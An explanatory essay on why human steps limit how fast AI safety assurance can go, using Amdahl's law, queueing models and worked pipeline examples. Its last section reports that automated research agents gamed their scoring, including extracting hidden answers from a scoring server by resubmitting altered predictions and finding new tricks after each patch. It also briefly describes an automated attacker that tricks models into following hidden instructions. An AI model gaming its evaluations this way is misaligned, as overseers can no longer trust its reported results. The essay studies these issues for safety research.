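# Amdahl's law and the human steps in automated AI safety assurance

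## Amdahl's law and the steps of AI safety assurance

AI safety assurance is the work of determining whether an AI model is safe enough to use and justifying the answer. A company that trains a frontier model, one near the limit of current capabilities, has to decide which harms to rule out, test the model for them, interpret the results and record its reasons for going ahead. AI systems now do a good part of this work, some of it very fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up part of a process can make the whole faster by at most a factor of one divided by the share of the original time spent on the rest. If people still do a third of the work at the old pace, the whole process can get at most three times faster, however fast the AI systems become.

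### The law and its formula

Amdahl's law comes from Amdahl (1967), a conference paper in which Gene Amdahl of IBM argued against the popular idea of building computers out of many processors. Programs of the time used about 40% of their instructions to manage data. Amdahl called this work housekeeping, and it seemed impossible to run in parallel. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve housekeeping's share but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit any such machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. He concluded that effort put into parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

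The paper has no equations. Later writers supplied the formula, which is easy to derive. Count the original time as 1. Let p be the share of it that gets faster, and s the factor by which it does so. The untouched part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part now takes p/s, so

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). *Moore's Law*, a teaching page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives the same limit for a machine with any number of processors. Amdahl's own figures are consistent with it, since a sequential share of one fifth limits the speedup to five and a share of one seventh limits it to seven.

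In assurance, 1 − p is the human share, the fraction of the original elapsed time taken by steps that people still do. Elapsed time can differ a lot from effort. If a review board needs one hour but cannot meet for two weeks, the step counts as two weeks in the formula. The formula also treats the human share as a constant, which critics of the argument dispute.

### Five steps from a new model to a decision

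The assurance pipeline is the sequence of steps a company takes to reach a justified decision about whether a new AI model is safe enough to use. Companies divide the work differently, but five steps cover most of it. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company described at length how it tested the model for biological weapons risk.

The pipeline begins with a specification, a precise and checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. The specification rests on a threat model, an account of who or what might cause the harm and how. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if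 it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. People choose and revise these wordings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the CB-2 threshold used to cover any model that could "significantly help" with novel weapons, and that Anthropic has since rewritten it. AI can suggest wordings, but Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that it cannot yet judge whether a wording captures the right worry, and did not expect that to change within 18 months.

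The next step is building tests, which means turning the threshold into tasks that a model can pass or fail. People and machines share this work. Anthropic developed its long virology tasks with three outside organisations, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Its tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) use about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the company's method. Machines do more of the work in security testing. The firm Gray Swan trains an attacking system, Shade, that keeps refining its attempts to trick a model into following hidden malicious instructions. Tests also become less informative as models' scores approach the top of the scale, which is partly why Anthropic called one result for Mythos 5.1, on running covert influence campaigns, inconclusive.

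Running and grading tests are the most automated steps in safety assurance. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, an investigator model probes the model under test in 2,300 sessions, and a judge model scores its behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts for its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, and its experts read hundreds. Staff read a far smaller share after Anthropic discovered that contractors had held some 133 million exchanges with its models while the biological weapons filters were off. The Next Web reported that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 screen the exchanges, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and staff read the 62 that did not, plus 30 others picked at random. Some tests still run at a human pace. One biology exercise for Mythos 5.1 paired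 five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Only two teams included plant disease specialists, because the exercise tested whether generalists with the model could match specialists. Independent experts then graded the plans.

Judging significance means deciding what test results imply about real danger, including how far they generalise and whether separate results are independent. Scores alone are seldom enough to decide this. Anthropic had marked 0.80 as a notable result on its two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had passed CB-1, and chose to treat it as if it had. It ruled out CB-2 for reasons that no single test measures, including the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic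 judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's November successor, Mowshowitz (2026) described such threshold decisions as "a function of vibes", but granted that most of them turn out well. He also asked what higher number would have triggered CB-2. That question goes back to the specification at the start of the pipeline, because a loose one saves time there but leaves people more to decide at this step.

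The last step produces a safety case and a sign-off. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace and automotive engineers also use safety cases, often drawing the argument as a diagram that links claims to evidence. Anthropic's closest equivalent is the risk report, a published assessment of the dangers a developer's models pose and why the developer finds them acceptable. The argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Sign-off is the decision by an accountable person or body to accept the argument and let the system be used.

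AI also helps with this step, but so far only by advising. A Claude model reviewed the draft of the August report in 24 minutes and made criticisms that Anthropic called fair and published. It also disclosed that senior people had argued on both sides of the decision to raise the risk rating from "very low" to "low". *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of language models as reviewers of safety arguments, concluded that they could not yet replace human reviewers. Signing takes seconds, and the rest of the time goes into reading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. If that is right, nobody can shorten sign-off much by skipping the reading.

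In real pipelines, the five steps overlap and repeat. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that developers write only once a model is finished; in their tradition, the argument starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. People also return to earlier work because of results. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some practice environments rewarded the model for guessing passwords. It then audited all its environments of that type and withdrew about half of them from future training. Overlap shortens the elapsed time and loops lengthen it, so adding up the time for each step gives only an approximation.

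### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a model takes 100 days to pass through the pipeline, and AI then makes both testing steps 50 times faster. That speedup is generous, because people still do much of the test building.

| Step | Days at first | Testing 50 times faster | Judging time also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and threat model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Building tests | 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
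| Running and grading tests | 35 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Judging significance | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Safety case and sign-off | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 36.3 | 28.8 |
| Speedup | 1 | 2.75 | 3.47 |

The testing steps take 65 of the 100 days, so p is 0.65 and the human share is 0.35. With s at 50, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.35 + 0.013), or 2.75. Infinitely fast testing would give 1/0.35, or 2.86, so the 50-fold speedup already provides nearly all the available gain. Making the tests another 20 times faster would save only about 1.2 days.

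Halving the time for judging significance saves seven and a half days and raises the speedup to 3.47. Faster testing alone could not have achieved this, because it would have left the 35 human days unchanged. At this point, a modest improvement in a slow step saves more time than a large one in a fast step. Amdahl gave the same advice in 1967, though the bottleneck he described was the sequential processor rather than people.

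The 36.3 days are the pipeline's latency, the time one model takes to pass through it. If a separate team runs each step and several models are in the pipeline at once, the slowest step sets the throughput, the number of models the pipeline can handle in a given period. Before the speed-up, the slowest step is the 35 days of running and grading, so one model comes out every 35 days. After the speed-up, it is the 15 days of judging. A second team of judges would raise the rate to one model every ten days, but each model would still take 36.3 days.

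Developers need both quantities because they now release models in quick succession. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated September 22, three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1. A pipeline that delivers a model every 15 days can keep up, but one that takes 35 days per model falls further behind with each release.

### The claim that people set the pace

Writers on AI first applied Amdahl's law to the speed of AI research. One dispute concerned *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. In the discussion thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a critic argued that the slowest step can hold up a complex process, even if excellent choices elsewhere make up for some of the delay. One reply was that the forecast's milestones already require AI to beat people at whichever task would otherwise be the bottleneck. *The Novelty Bottleneck*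 (2026) cites Amdahl in a general framework for how human effort scales in AI-assisted work.

The most prominent use of Amdahl's law came from an AI developer in June 2026, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, applied it to organisations. A typical Anthropic engineer was by then merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thought this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, and human code review had become a new bottleneck. Favaro and Clark thought that in the most likely near future, AI would do most of the development work while people continued to set research directions and judge results. Those two jobs correspond closely to specification and judging significance. However, the bottleneck Anthropic observed was in engineering, and applying the point to safety assurance requires a further argument.

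*Automation collapse*, an essay on handing safety research to AI, argues that people would still have to justify relying on the results. Suppose an AI system invents a new method for training safe models, and people accept it because the resulting models pass their tests. Somebody then has to write down and defend a reason to believe that the tests would have caught an unsafe model, just as for a method that people had devised. If people check the AI's reasoning directly instead, they have more to read. The essay leaves aside the case in which people trust AI systems to know when they are right, which is the obvious way to avoid this conclusion for anyone who believes such trust can be earned.

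*Research with AI Agents* (2026) similarly concludes from everyday scientific practice that checking is the current bottleneck, because AI produces text and code quickly and people can check only a limited amount of it. In *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the speaker warned that if large amounts of fast AI labour push capabilities forward while slow humans hold up the safety work, developers must either restrain capabilities severely or run a serious risk.

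The claim to be tested is that the human steps determine how fast assurance can proceed. One question is which steps stay with people, and for how long. Amdahl wrote of bottlenecks in computers, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks," but he conceded in the same passage that engineers had overcome each of them in turn.

The other question is whether human throughput then determines the assurance lag, the time between a model's first use and a completed, justified judgement of its safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a similar "oversight gap" between the oversight that a situation demands and the oversight that people achieve. Automation can widen that gap by speeding up AI progress, which increases the oversight needed, and by leaving fewer researchers to provide it. The assurance lag expresses a similar shortfall in days, and it can be long. For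 example, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on May 8.

The lag depends on when use starts as well as on latency. In the invented example, a developer who releases the model on day 20 of a 36.3-day pipeline has a lag of 16.3 days, and one who waits for the sign-off has none. The end of the lag can also be uncertain. In August 2026 Anthropic changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The February judgement had been complete for six months, but part of its justification was missing because the report had overlooked the contractors' unfiltered access.

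## When the human share is not a constant

Amdahl's formula describes one job of fixed size, with a human share that stays constant while the rest speeds up. In real assurance work, models arrive one after another and may have to wait, more testing can give people more to check, and AI may take over part of the slow work or make some of it unnecessary. Some of these complications make the human steps a tighter limit than they are in the formula, and others make them a looser one.

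### Waiting for a review

The 100-day example contained 35 days of human work per model. Suppose one team does all of it, one model at a time, and a new model arrives every 30 days. The team is still busy with the first model when the second arrives, so the second waits five days. The third waits ten. The thirteenth, which arrives about a year after the first, waits 60 days and then needs its own 35 days of work, so its latency is 95 days even though the reviews are no slower.

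A second team would remove the queue, because two teams can finish a model every 17.5 days, but each review would still take 35.

Queues also form when a team has time to spare, because work arrives irregularly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output. If tasks arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is

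wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the fraction of the team's time that reviews take up, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If models arrive every 40 days on average and each review takes exactly 35 days, ρ is 0.875 and c is zero. The average wait is then 7 × ½ × 35, or about 122 days. Shortening each review to 30 days reduces the average wait to 45 days.

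Companies plan their releases, so whole models do not arrive at random, and real waits should be much shorter than the queueing formula gives. The formula suits smaller items better, such as code changes or incident reports. Still, when a team is close to full capacity, saving a little human time can shorten the wait by far more than the time saved. Amdahl's formula leaves out this effect because it does not include a queue.

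AI assistance can also lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI produces a quick draft, a person checks it, and any error the person misses comes back later as repair work. Most tasks then need less human time, but a few need much more. Since the wait depends on the variation in task time as well as the average, it can grow even when the average falls. AI lets an overloaded team keep up only if it handles enough of the tasks, and only if checking plus expected repairs takes less time than doing the work by hand.

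The same model predicts that busy reviewers will check less. Time spent on one draft delays every other task, so a rational reviewer with more work waiting lets more of the moderately risky drafts through unread. This prediction comes from mathematics, not from observing reviewers. If it holds for safety work, a shortage of people will lead to less checking as well as delays, so the delays alone will understate the shortage.

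*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) takes a stricter view of thin checking. It argues that nobody can take personal responsibility for decisions that arrive faster than people can understand them, and that seeing that the automated tests passed does not count as understanding. The paper sets a standard for what reviewers ought to do and does not try to measure how well they do it.

### Adding people to one review

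The easy way to use more people is to give each team its own model. Adding people to the same review works less well, and *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) explains why for software projects. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without needing to talk to each other, as in picking cotton. In most other work, somebody has to train the newcomers, and a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate, so four people form six times as many pairs as two.

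Brooks gives the example of three people who should finish a project in four months but take two months to do the first month's work, so their manager adds two more people. If training them takes a month and occupies one of the original three, it uses three person-months that were not in the plan. At the end of the third month, the project is as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks's law, which he introduced as an outrageous oversimplification, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The law is about late projects, and a company that trains its reviewers before it needs them avoids part of the delay.

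Some assurance work is easy to divide. Biologists and security specialists, for example, can examine separate threats at the same time. But someone has to understand all of their results to decide whether they are independent, or whether the combined risk is acceptable, so that work is harder to divide.

Replacing the people with AI would not remove every limit of this kind. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that even fully automated research can use only a limited number of workers at once. Some experiments have steps that must be done in order, and the workers still have to avoid duplicating each other's work and combine their findings. Copies of one AI model should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their logs. But Trammell adds that today's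 copies have highly correlated biases. This is a particular drawback in reviewers, because copies with the same blind spot will tend to miss the same fault.

### The novelty bottleneck

Amdahl's formula also leaves open what happens to the human work when the job gets bigger. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang models a task as E small decisions and divides the human effort into four parts:

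- People specify what they want wherever the AI cannot infer it. The fraction of such decisions is the task's novelty, ν, so this costs νE.
- They inspect the output, at a cost of c_v per decision.
- They correct errors, at a cost of c_c per decision. Liang treats the AI's work as drifting at random away from what people intended. To keep the drift within bounds people must step in at regular intervals, so a task twice as long needs twice as many corrections.
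- They break the task into pieces the AI can handle, which Liang takes to cost a constant c_d per decision.

Adding these together gives

human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

A better AI makes the terms in brackets smaller, but human effort stays proportional to the size of the task unless all four reach zero. Liang concludes that people's work must either grow in proportion to the task or, if the AI can do everything, not grow at all. In assurance, this would mean that doubling the number of threats or test results always doubles the human work, until the AI can do everything and almost no human work is needed.

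That conclusion depends on five assumptions, and Liang discusses how each might fail. One is that the decisions are independent, but a single high-level decision can settle many smaller ones. For example, when Anthropic chose to treat Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, it no longer had to establish exactly what each borderline virology score meant. Such decisions would make human effort grow more slowly than the task, though Liang expects only slightly more slowly.

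Liang also assumes that a decision either needs a person or does not. A real AI might get a certain kind of decision right 70% of the time. This makes the boundary less sharp but changes little else, because human effort remains proportional to the number of decisions as long as each one has some fixed chance of needing a person.

The third assumption, that checking means inspecting, matters most for assurance. Liang accepts that it fails where a machine can do the checking, as with mathematical proofs or code that comes with good tests. It also fails for some questions that people answer by reading. People can estimate how often a model misbehaves by reading a random sample, and the precision of the estimate depends on the sample's size. If 300 random transcripts contain no misbehaviour, the true rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence, whether the full set holds a hundred thousand transcripts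 or ten million. But if only one transcript contains a disaster, a person who reads 5% of them has a 5% chance of seeing it. Assurance involves both estimating rates and finding rare failures, and the assumption holds only for the second.

Liang also assumes that people know what they want before the work starts. If they discover this only by reacting to results, as often happens in exploratory work, they have to be more involved. If an AI pursues its own goals, people don't need to specify them, and the model no longer applies.

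The final assumption is that the AI does not learn during the task, which Liang considers the assumption most likely to invalidate the model. Suppose the chance that the AI needs to ask a person about a decision falls from 1 at the first decision to 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. It would then ask roughly 7 questions in a task of 1,000 decisions and roughly 10 in a task of 10,000. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned this way.

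Liang's simulations add no evidence for the model, as Liang notes. They covered tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and four combinations of task and AI, and human effort always grew in almost exact proportion to task size. This was inevitable because the program assigns a fixed amount of effort to each novel decision, each check and each error. In the medium-novelty case, 30% of decisions are novel and take 1 unit each, every check takes 0.05, and the AI errs in 24.5% of decisions, with each error taking 2 units. That adds up to 0.84 units per decision, and the simulation gave 0.841.

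The human effort each decision takes may matter more to a developer than strict proportionality. When Liang kept the novelty the same but made the AI more accurate and able to catch most of its own mistakes, effort fell from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. The same proportional reduction would cut 35 human days to 15.

The paper also extends the model to teams and derives an AI version of Brooks's law. Faster agents let each person produce more, which gives colleagues more to integrate. With Liang's chosen figures, making the agents ten times as productive shrinks the ideal team for a 5,000-decision task from 100 people to 18, but cuts the shortest possible completion time only from 100 units to about 55.

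### Doing more in the same time

In an older reply to Amdahl, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) of Sandia National Laboratories pointed out that people usually use a more powerful computer to solve a bigger problem in about the same time, rather than the same problem faster. Sandia had a machine with 1,024 processors and three practical programs whose sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula would limit their speedup to between about 110 and 200. Sandia achieved 1,016 to 1,021 because the parallel part of the work grew with the machine while the sequential part, such as loading the program, stayed about the same.

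This result became known as Gustafson's law. Applied to the 100-day pipeline, it means the company still spends 65 days on testing but uses the 50-fold speedup to run 50 times as many tests. That testing would have taken 3,250 days at the old speed, and the human work still takes 35 days. In total, the company does almost 33 times as much work in the same 100 days, compared with the speedup of 2.75 under Amdahl's law.

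The decision still takes 100 days, so Gustafson's law does not help someone who wants it sooner. The law also requires the human part to stay the same size while the results multiply by 50. Loading a program takes about as long for a large problem as for a small one, but interpreting more test results may take longer. Gustafson's law and Liang's model conflict directly on this point, and the Sandia measurements cannot settle it because they involved no human judgement. Even if people could keep up, 50 times as many tests would not give 50 times as much confidence if most repeated what others had covered.

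### Replacing judgement with testing

Faster testing might also replace some of the human work. A result that a panel would argue over for a week may become clear after ten times as many trials. Some steps may prove unnecessary and were kept only because they took little time compared with everything else. Amdahl's formula excludes both possibilities because it assumes that every model needs the same amount of each kind of work as before.

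Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Kwa (2026), a note by a researcher at METR, explains it with shopping. Extra left shoes are almost useless without right shoes, so their elasticity is close to zero. Butter and margarine can replace each other, so theirs is high. Writing σ for the elasticity, and keeping p for the accelerated share and s for its speedup, Kwa's formula becomes

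speedup = [p × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is zero, this formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes s^p. The table applies the formula to the 100-day pipeline with testing 50 times faster, assuming the company divides its time optimally.

| Elasticity | Total days | Human days | Testing, in days at the old speed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.3 | 35 | 65 | 2.75 |
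| 0.5 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 203 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 256 | 12.7 |

Each row is assumed to give equally good assurance. This is hard to believe of the bottom row for a decision about biological weapons, since it would mean that four times the testing can replace more than nine tenths of the human work. But the middle row involves only moderate substitution, and it still cuts the total time almost in half compared with Amdahl's law.

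Estimates of the elasticity come from AI research and vary. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, and coding and their other work were useful only in a fixed ratio, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa therefore put the elasticity at 0.5 or higher. The inference is weaker if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if people produce code of little value because it has become easy and fun. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's note.

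*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour and computing power can replace each other. The implications depended heavily on how the model represented research, especially on whether progress requires experiments at the largest scale.

Modest differences in elasticity have large effects once AI can do most of the tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a value of 0.61. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks with unlimited computing power, and all the human researchers work on the remaining tenth. Research could then go at most 10 times faster if the elasticity is zero, but up to about 366 times faster if it is 0.61. Tadepalli also lets the human-only share of tasks shrink as AI improves, though it never reaches zero.

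None of these figures measures how well testing replaces judgement in safety work. Tadepalli's calculation also assumes that researchers can move freely to whatever work remains, but a person who builds tests may not be qualified to judge a biological threat. The elasticity may also change. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that the benefit of better AI can fall as scarce inputs become bottlenecks, including human labour if AI can help with only some parts of research. A company may find the first few days of judgement much easier to replace with testing than the last few.

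### Speeding up the slow step itself

The remaining reply is that AI will do the slow steps too. This argument dominated the 2025 dispute over the *AI 2027* forecast. The forecast estimated that reaching superintelligence would take well over a century of human research without AI's help. It shortened this to a few years by assuming that AI would multiply the pace of research by 5 at first, then by 25, 250 and eventually 2,000.

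Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that such factors were possible only if AI accelerated nearly every part of the research. He wrote that, in practice, Amdahl's law often begins to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. The forecasters had already answered a version of this objection. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Research could still go more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments. Newman replied that few bottlenecks are so easy to compensate for, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire late.

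He illustrated the point with 200 research activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superb at 190 of them but no help with the other 10, at least 1% of the work stays at its old speed, and progress can be at most 100 times faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted the arithmetic but argued that an AI that is only as good as people at those 10 activities can still do them faster. If it works at 30 times human speed, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. Newman answered that AI would be incompetent at some activities for some time, so running many fast copies would not help. Greenblatt replied that the definitions of the forecast's later milestones already ruled out such gaps. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed but stressed how uncertain the estimates were.

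Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, and he later withdrew his expectation that the law would limit progress once AI had reached them. He still doubted that AI would reach them as soon as the forecast implied. If the milestones are as broad as Greenblatt said, reaching the first ones without such help could take much longer. The remaining disagreement was mostly about when AI would become competent at the last few activities, which Amdahl's law cannot be used to predict.

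In assurance, the gain from automating a slow step is easy to calculate. If AI also took over the 15 days of judging and did it 30 times faster, the 100-day pipeline would take 21.8 days, 20 of them spent on human work. The maximum speedup would rise from 2.86 to 5.

AI's ability to do the judging only partly settles whether a company should let it. Cunningham and colleagues note that people may keep doing research that AI could do equally well, because of regulation or slow adoption. Another reason to keep people involved in assurance is that the AI judge may share the faults of the model it is judging. A developer needs evidence that the judge is reliable, and people have to assess that evidence at least once. The human work per model could become small if the evidence holds for many models, but much of that work has to be repeated if every new judge needs a new assessment.

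### What a case has to measure

Whether people set the pace of safety assurance depends on four quantities. One is the human time each model requires, in hours of work and elapsed days. Comparing it with the rate at which new models arrive shows whether a queue will form. That rate may rise as AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has raised research productivity by about 9%. That is below the 15% at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power, but they see signs that this effect is growing.

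The other two quantities are review coverage, the fraction of machine output that a person examines, and the error rate, which includes missed problems and false alarms. Without them, we can't tell whether a drop in human time means that people have become more efficient or are just reading less. Suppose a model produces 10,000 transcripts that take three minutes each to read. Reading all of them takes 500 hours, and reading a random 5% takes 25. If reviewers recognise 80% of the problems in the transcripts they read, sampling reduces the chance of catching a single bad transcript from 80% to 4%. Slower reading helps only up to a point. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra hour of review catches fewer errors than the last, and that some errors survive any amount of it.

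These figures make it possible to check whether human throughput is causing a long assurance lag. If it is, the lag should shrink when the developer adds a qualified team and grow when models arrive faster, provided coverage and error rates stay the same. If neither change affects the lag, it has some other cause, such as a laboratory experiment that takes a fixed number of weeks or a company's decision to release the model before finishing the assessment.

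## Automated alignment researchers: people choose the problem and the measure

In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic gave AI agents nearly all the work of a research project, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. The agents did alignment research, which tries to fix unsafe behaviour, rather than assurance. But alignment research and assurance both depend on somebody first defining a failure and building a test for it.

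### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment concerned weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of that problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model learns from the labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each training method by the performance gap recovered:

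PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chatbot replies, where the task was to predict which of two replies was better. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

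People chose a problem that, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges, was unusually easy to automate because it had a single objective measure of success. They picked two models far enough apart in ability to leave a gap worth closing, and small enough to train in under two hours. They built three datasets and removed patterns that would give the answers away. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and finished at almost three times the human score instead of four times.

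The agents still found ways to game the measure. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. A cap on submissions stopped such tricks only when it was as low as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after each patch. Wen and colleagues ended up using only the chat data for the main search, so people were still working on the measure after the agents had started.

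The results transferred unevenly. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human score on coding, while the second-best made coding performance worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, within the noise. That method compares the teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences to estimate which labels are wrong. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for the preferences badly, because they made the model choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first. They report that this method had scored 0.78 on the small models, although Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective.

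### Ten failures with public benchmarks

For the broader August experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that researchers could already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix one failure at a time in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

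For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours searching for a fix. In each round, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and a monitoring model checked the code against the rules. The target model then trained for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.

A method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks scores 0.4, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.57. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, it scores zero. Requiring progress on several benchmarks was important. When a team of agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model reads), its best method closed 70.9%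 of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another.

The fixes closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Results were better in almost every case under Petri, an open-source tool for the kind of automated audit Anthropic runs on its own models. But the check for lost abilities was coarse and could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases.

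For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison mainly as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

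A second comparison is better evidence of which steps people can give up. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because the agents converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts. In April, vague human directions had helped a great deal. The tasks were different, and the August agents could all read a survey of published research, so human ideas reached them anyway. Still, by August the agents no longer seemed to need a person to suggest a method.

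The August methods also did better on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten failures in a version of the more capable Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising its score on the same audit, which covered only those ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

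### The human steps and their cost

| Human step | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | One problem with a clear score; time not reported | Ten failures with existing benchmarks; time not reported |
| Building or checking the measure | Three datasets and a scoring system; "substantial effort" | 40 to 60 benchmarks; an estimated 100 to 150 hours of checking |
| Setting rules and directions | Nine vague starting points; time not reported | Briefings and rules for the monitor; time not reported |
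| Providing a human comparison | Two researchers for seven days | Up to 240 hours for 30 ideas, plus expert review |
| Understanding the methods | Far less time than inventing them | Time not reported |

A company using such agents routinely would need the measures but not the human comparisons, which took a lot of time. In August, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that the labels were correct and that the test provoked the intended behaviour rather than confusion. Ten failures would need 40 to 60 benchmarks, at three to five per failure plus one held back. At an assumed three minutes per item, checking them would take 100 to 150 hours. Rejected candidates would add to this total, but some of the benchmarks are parts of a single larger one, which would reduce it.

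One person would need two and a half to four weeks for that work. The agents need at most two days if all ten searches run at once, so the human work would take about nine tenths of the elapsed time. Even infinitely fast agents would save no more than two days. But the human work is easy to divide, and ten people who each took one failure would have little to coordinate and could finish in about two working days.

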